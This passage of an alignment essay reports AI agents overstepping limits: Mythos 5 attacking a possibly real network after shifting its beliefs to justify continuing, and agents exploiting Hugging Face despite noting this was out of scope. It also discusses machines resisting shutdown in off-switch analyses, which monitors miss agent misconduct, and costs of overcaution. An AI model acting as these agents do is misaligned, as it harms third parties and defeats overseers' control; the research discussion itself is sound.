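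The researchers also added signs that the network was real and reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. It acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it took about as many actions outside its intended environment as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the network was real stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated route in 22 per cent of reruns.

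In another experiment, the researchers measured how long the model would follow a plain instruction by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since, and 40 per cent when it had taken three. Without the reminder, it never stopped. The reminder's meaning stayed the same, so it can't explain the decline. Perhaps the model gave less weight to older text, or perhaps its own recent work made it more likely to continue.

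Even the model's stated beliefs didn't justify the plan. In a follow-up test, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that the target was real, and it said 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent at most. Suppose success is worth one point if the target is simulated, and an attack costs *H* points if it is real. With a probability *p* that the target is real, attacking has a positive expected utility only if

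*H* < (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If there is a 5 per cent chance that the target is real, attacking is worthwhile only if *H*, the harm of breaking into a stranger's computer relative to the benefit of succeeding in an exercise, is less than 19. At 1 per cent, the limit is 99. Most people would surely set *H* higher than either, or would at least check whether the target was real before attacking. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was.

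Saying that Mythos 5 knew and didn't care oversimplifies what happened, because a clear statement did change what it did, and Anthropic found no sign that it had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide its actions. Its private beliefs are also uncertain. Tools that translate the network's internal activity into words gave hints that it registered the internet as real in 19 per cent of the steps where it called the environment simulated, but Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions. The model's conclusions about the world seem to have shifted towards whatever let it continue, unlike those of an ideal Bayesian agent, which keeps its beliefs separate from its utilities.

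A mistaken belief plays a smaller part in two other cases. Großmann quotes an investigation by the evaluation group METR into OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. This is the clearest example of an AI system that recognised what people intended and acted against it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

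Developers can reduce this behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took such an action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

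### Asking a model to be the judge

The incidents are also a small test of Barnett's proposal to use a language model's answers as a value function. The separate copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence much better than the copy doing the task, which suggests that designers should keep the judge separate from the agent. But the judge also has to avoid being misled by the agent's arguments. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

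A superintelligence would test a judge far more severely. Suppose a judge wrongly gives top marks to one plan in a million. Someone who asks about a single ordinary plan will almost never see this mistake. But an agent that searches ten million plans for the highest score will find about ten such mistakes on average, and if they outscore every good plan, it will choose one of them. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^10,000,000, or about 99.995 per cent.

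There is some evidence of this effect in present systems. Großmann cites experiments in which Leo Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a learned reward. They used a separate reward model to represent people's real preferences. At first both scores rose, but with more optimisation the learned reward kept rising while the separate model's score fell. Those experiments used ordinary text, and nobody knows how quickly the scores would diverge for plans that reshape the physical world.

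Turner's question about the molecular smiley face can't settle this, because people have discussed that example online since 2006 and the answer is probably in a language model's training text. A better test would use cases that are absent from that text but that people can still judge with confidence. Such cases are hard to invent, because anyone who describes one is using concepts the model has already learned from other people. When people haven't reached a verdict, as with life support in ancient Greece, we have nothing to compare the model's answer with.

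## Can an agent act well before it knows which category was meant?

When people haven't reached a verdict on a case, no judge can report one, so an agent may have to act while the question is still open. It could ask, let people stop it, or avoid anything that would be terrible under a reading it hasn't ruled out. If it simply acts on its best guess, the result can be very bad even when the guess is almost right.

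### The cost of a near miss

Suppose an agent has to pick one of 10,000 options and is considering two goals. The goals agree about 9,990 options and give each a score between 0 and 1. The other ten score +100 under the wrong goal and −100 under the intended one. An agent that picked at random would lose about 0.1 on average from those ten, but one that maximised the wrong goal would always pick one of them and lose 100.

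Averaging over both goals doesn't help much. If the agent is 99 per cent sure of the wrong goal, each of the ten options has an expected utility of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98, and nothing else scores above 1. The agent will pick one of the ten whenever it is more than 50.5 per cent sure of the wrong goal.

An agent could optimise less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this among the proposed remedies. For example, suppose the 1,000 options with the highest scores include ten bad ones, each of which would lose 100, and one of those ten has the top score. An agent that chose the top option would lose 100, while one that picked at random from the 1,000 would lose 1 on average from the bad options. But picking at random would also give up most of the benefit of finding the best option when the agent's goal was right.

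*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how such losses arise when a goal leaves something out. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, because users have limited attention. Suppose the system is scored only on revenue and engagement, and starts with those two at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total value of 16. As it raises its score, the total value first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero.

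Their theorem says that for any level of utility you name, an agent with an incomplete goal will eventually push people below it. It makes several assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute missing from the goal can become bad enough.
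- The agent pushes its own score as high as it can go.

In the example, nothing falls below zero, so the third assumption fails and the loss is limited. The theorem also covers only goals that omit an attribute, which not every misdrawn category does. A rule that accepts the 20-nanometre paperclip does omit one, because it ignores whether the clip can hold paper.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

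An agent could read its instructions less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name, in which the agent treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't mention.

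The agent assumes that Alice was good, though not perfect, at choosing a reward for the environment she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

Here *V* is the average true reward that the robot would earn in the training environment by following the stated reward, and β is how competent the robot assumes Alice to be. Since the training environment contains no lava, two possible true rewards that differ only in how they value lava give the same *V*. The robot's beliefs about the value of lava therefore stay at their prior when it learns the stated reward. It doesn't take Alice's silence about lava as evidence that lava is harmless, but it hasn't learned that lava is bad either.

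The robot still needs a way to act on its doubt, since maximising the average of the plausible rewards would give it another fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it sample plausible reward functions and choose the path whose worst score across them is highest. They tested this in a grid world where lava covered 5 per cent of the new maps. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no sensor for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sorted terrain into dirt, grass and target. The robot then had to find a reward based on its raw measurements that would match behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and also judge how unsure to be about that reward.

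A worst-case rule also needs a zero point. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which path is best under it, but can change which function gives a path its worst score. If designers set one option to zero under every plausible reward, the robot will choose it unless another option is better under all of them. Setting the starting square to zero makes the robot stay there when it is very unsure. In the tests, the best zero point was the robot's average behaviour in training, probably because the new maps usually allowed similar paths.

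The method would still have two weaknesses if a superintelligence used it. Its prior has to include something close to the true reward, and it assumes that designers' mistakes are random, when many are systematic.

### Asking about disagreements

The agent could use its remaining doubt to decide what to ask. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer picks a reward from a set of options, and the choice is evidence about the true reward. The same idea works for categories. Designers can train several classifiers on the same labels and ask people about the cases where the classifiers disagree. After five labels in the warehouse, eight categories still fitted, and three well-chosen questions would identify the right one. A thousand candidates would take about ten questions if each answer ruled out half of those left.

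An agent also doesn't have to identify the category completely, because it only needs answers about the things it plans to do. In the example with 10,000 options, asking about any one of the ten disputed options would settle which goal is right.

Although disagreement among classifiers is a good warning sign, their agreement is weak evidence of safety. If ten classifiers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of accepting a 20-nanometre paperclip, they would all agree only about one time in 500. But networks trained on the same labels by the same method have similar inductive biases, so they could all accept the clip for the same bad reason. The people giving the answers can also be fooled by silver paint, or may not have made up their minds.

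A maximiser asks only if it expects to gain by asking. If the agent with 10,000 options is 99 per cent sure of the wrong goal, it expects 98 points from acting at once. It expects 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = 99.01 from asking first, so it will ask if doing so loses it less than about one point. At 99.99 per cent, asking adds only 0.01 points. A mistake would harm people just as much in both cases, but the more confident agent has almost no reason to check.

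### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, a human and a machine both score points according to the human's goal, but only the human knows it. So the machine has a reason to learn from what the human does, and the human has a reason to choose actions that reveal the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what the machine should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

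*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this set-up to study when a machine would let somebody switch it off. Suppose a machine plans to ship a box. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that shipping is worth 10 points to the customer and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −50. Shipping at once is worth 4 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine announces its plan and waits, a customer who knows what they want will allow a good shipment and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. In general, if *U* is the plan's value to such a customer, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the larger of E[*U*] and 0.

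This assumes that the customer never makes a mistake. If they choose wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 14*e*, and the machine prefers to act alone once *e* is above 36 per cent. If the machine is 99.9 per cent sure that the shipment is good, that limit drops to 0.5 per cent. So a machine defers when its doubt about what people want is large compared with its doubt about their judgement. A machine with no doubt about what people want has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. Sometimes it is right not to defer, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

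A superintelligence might put adults in the toddler's position, because it would know much that they don't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even a machine with the right goal to resist being switched off. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will shut down appropriately if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows everything the human has observed.

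For a long time, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *The Oversight Game* reports that in 2025 a method called AssistanceZero gave effective help in a Minecraft building environment with more than 10^400 possible goals. This is good evidence that a machine can help before it knows exactly what somebody wants, although the environment defines the possible goals in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies people whose preferences change from one round to the next, but it fixes the sequence of preferences before play begins. The assistant therefore can't change what people want, whereas a superintelligence probably could.

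*The Specification Trap* extends its doubts about utility functions to these machines, which are uncertain which utility function people have but assume that people have one.

### When the agent's model of people is wrong

An agent defers because of what it believes about people, so a mistake in those beliefs can remove its reason to defer. Carey (2017) gives an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the human's preferences that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human knows θ and gives instructions from which the machine can learn it. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign.

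The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about θ. It ignores the human's instruction to shut down because shutting down is worth 0. In the 5 per cent of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50 points. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the human can ever gain from the game.

Designers could instead hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown instruction. The human could then ask for the safe action and shut the machine down if it did anything else, which is worth 0.9 points on average. But the faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the instruction works if it can. Designers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then a machine with no fault would shut itself down too. They could also make the machine indifferent to shutdown by giving it whatever reward it would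 have received by continuing, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, would be enough to make the machine avoid it.

Carey points out that the earlier theorems assume the machine has the correct posterior, which a faulty machine lacks. This is a serious weakness, because people want an off switch most when something else has gone wrong.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a different objection, which doesn't depend on a typing error. Suppose an agent considers three goals equally likely. It starts on the first, and its programmers run for the off switch, so it rules that goal out. If it pursued a compromise between the other two, it might achieve half of what is possible. If it shut down and left the matter to people, who know the right goal but are less capable, they might achieve 60 per cent. Shutting down looks better than compromising,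 but the agent could do better still by avoiding being switched off, studying people until it knew which goal was right, and then achieving nearly 100 per cent.

The agent defers to people only because it believes that what they do depends on which goal is right, which means it can learn by watching them. Making it believe that it can't learn any more this way, an option Arbital discusses, would therefore remove its reason to defer.

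Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them their favourite colour. After they answer, they have no other information it needs.

In an exchange also reported in the blog post, Stuart Russell, who leads the main research group on assistance games, thought Yudkowsky's objection undersold the progress made by having a machine look for human values. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write an algorithm that finds it. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values must be much simpler than the values themselves. But he argued that nobody needs the off switch if the rule is perfect, and that if the rule is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong goal and then resist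 correction like any other agent.

Russell also maintained that an agent that starts with a weak prior and converges gradually would let itself be switched off. His claim has some merit, because if the intended goal is among the agent's candidates and the agent reads the evidence correctly, it will have learned what people want by the time it stops deferring, and stopping it then would be a mistake by their own standard. The objection applies to agents for which one of these conditions fails. It shows that deference can't make up for a bad prior or a bad model of how people's behaviour relates to their goals. Behaviour alone can't determine a person's goals, so designers have to get that model right by other means. Uncertainty can still help, because designers may have time to notice that they got the model wrong before the agent learns enough to stop deferring.

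### A bound on the probability of harm

Another approach is to leave the goal alone and block dangerous actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to consulting a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. The right expert may be outvoted if you average their predictions, but the true probability of harm can't exceed the committee's highest estimate. The system can ignore theories that the evidence has made very improbable.

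The agent ranks its theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose designers will accept a probability δ that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories will never be below the true probability of harm. This holds for every action at every time, even if the data change as the agent acts.

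For example, suppose δ is 5 per cent and the true theory had a prior of 1 per cent, so that α has to be less than 0.0005. Three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 29.9% | 0.2% |
| C | 0.1% | 90% |

Theory C's share is 0.001, so the system keeps it and treats the probability of harm as 90 per cent, even though the average prediction is only about 0.2 per cent.

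Designers don't know the prior of the true theory, so they have to choose α without knowing whether it is small enough. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, the universal prior gives it a weight of about 2^−1000, and α has to be smaller than that. The system would then keep almost every theory that the evidence hadn't flatly contradicted.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten slot-machine arms. A payout above a certain size makes the machine explode and ends the game, so seeking larger payouts is riskier. With a small α, the agent rarely died but earned little, because the guardrail rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the method did about as well as averaging over the theories. The limit on risk also matters, because small risks add up. Even a guardrail that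 used the true probabilities let the agent die often if it allowed a 10 per cent risk at each step, since 25 such steps carry a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

### What counts as harm?

The bound concerns an event called "harm", which is also a category. The designers don't have to write a definition, but they need some process that supplies data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave that process to future work.

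They do address one form of the difference between a fact and a report of it. Suppose one theory is about whether harm occurs and another is about whether anyone *records* harm. As long as the records are right, the evidence can't distinguish the two theories, and the system will probably keep both if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system can block the first attempt to tamper without knowing which theory the designers meant, which is an advantage over averaging.

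But this protection depends on the records having been right so far. When the warehouse inspector labelled three painted clips "good", that shifted the odds by a factor of about 970,000 towards the theory about the inspector's judgement. If the two theories had started with equal weight and α were 0.0005, the system would have dropped the theory about steel paperclips. People make predictable mistakes about harm too, so the theory the designers want might be among the first it drops.

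### A predictor without goals

Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, is working on a system that could estimate these probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Scientist AI", a predictor that answers questions about the world but has no preference about what happens as a result. Ordinary code around it would choose actions, and the predictor would check them for harm. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch and the predictor assesses it. The paper also proposes independent checks in case the predictor is wrong.

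In the first part of the design, the training data record a statement only as something that somebody wrote. If a web page states that a drug is safe, the system has to consider "the drug is safe" as one possible explanation of why somebody wrote that. Designers can later ask whether the drug is safe, not just what people would say about it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central to the system's explanations, because a single fact can explain what many different people write. They call this an assumption that researchers should test. The assumption is plausible for drugs, but less so for "murder", where what people write may depend more on their values than on any shared fact.

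This partly answers the problem of the diamond in the vault, because the system has to put its reasoning into statements that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still have knowledge it can't put into words.

The second part is a rule that training must never reward a prediction for its effects. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time, partly in response to published predictions. A predictor could steer the number to 5 by predicting "right" whenever it was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. Their condition requires the predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike, so if it pushes the number to the right at 3, it must push equally hard to the left at −3. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point. It could still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition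 rules out many hidden goals but not all.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If we group the possible predictors at the start of training by accuracy, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

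The algebra is simple, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a dangerous predictor must underestimate harm in many cases in a coordinated way. This is a counting argument, like the ones that critics of AI doom reject, but with the opposite conclusion. Comparing only equally accurate predictors avoids the most obvious mistake, which is to ignore that training favours accurate ones. Training might still favour dangerous predictors among the accurate ones, and nobody has measured *C*.

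The theorem also doesn't cover honest errors, misuse, or agents built around the predictor. The paper sets out requirements for a system, but nobody has yet shown how to meet them in full. It leaves designers to define harm, and acknowledges that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that their definition can be imperfect, because only the guardrail uses it and the predictor isn't trying to get around it. But if designers connect the predictor to a powerful agent, that agent may search for actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem.

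### The price of caution

An agent that considers enough possibilities can find a reason to reject almost any action. Suppose it keeps 100 theories, and each predicts serious harm from a different random 5 per cent of actions. The chance that an action passes all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. The robot that avoids lava is overcautious too, since it would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. More data may not stop an agent from rejecting harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories could fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour.

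Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove an extreme version. If an agent might ruin something missing from its goal for a tiny gain, switching it off at once has the best worst case, but achieves nothing. To do better, people have to assume something about the agent. If it never wastes resources, they can give it a goal that covers the things they currently care about most, then revise the goal as conditions change. In the recommendation example, they would ask for revenue and engagement at first, and stop the system when all four attributes reached 5. This is sure to make things better for a while if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and doesn't interfere with their revisions, but a superintelligence might meet neither condition.

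Doing nothing isn't always safe either. The Scientist AI's guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, and Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice. That is reasonable when somebody asks how to make a new virus. But if somebody asks how to get their mother out of a burning building, she could die without an answer. Designers would need a different default there, and to choose one they would have to say which risks are worth taking to save her.
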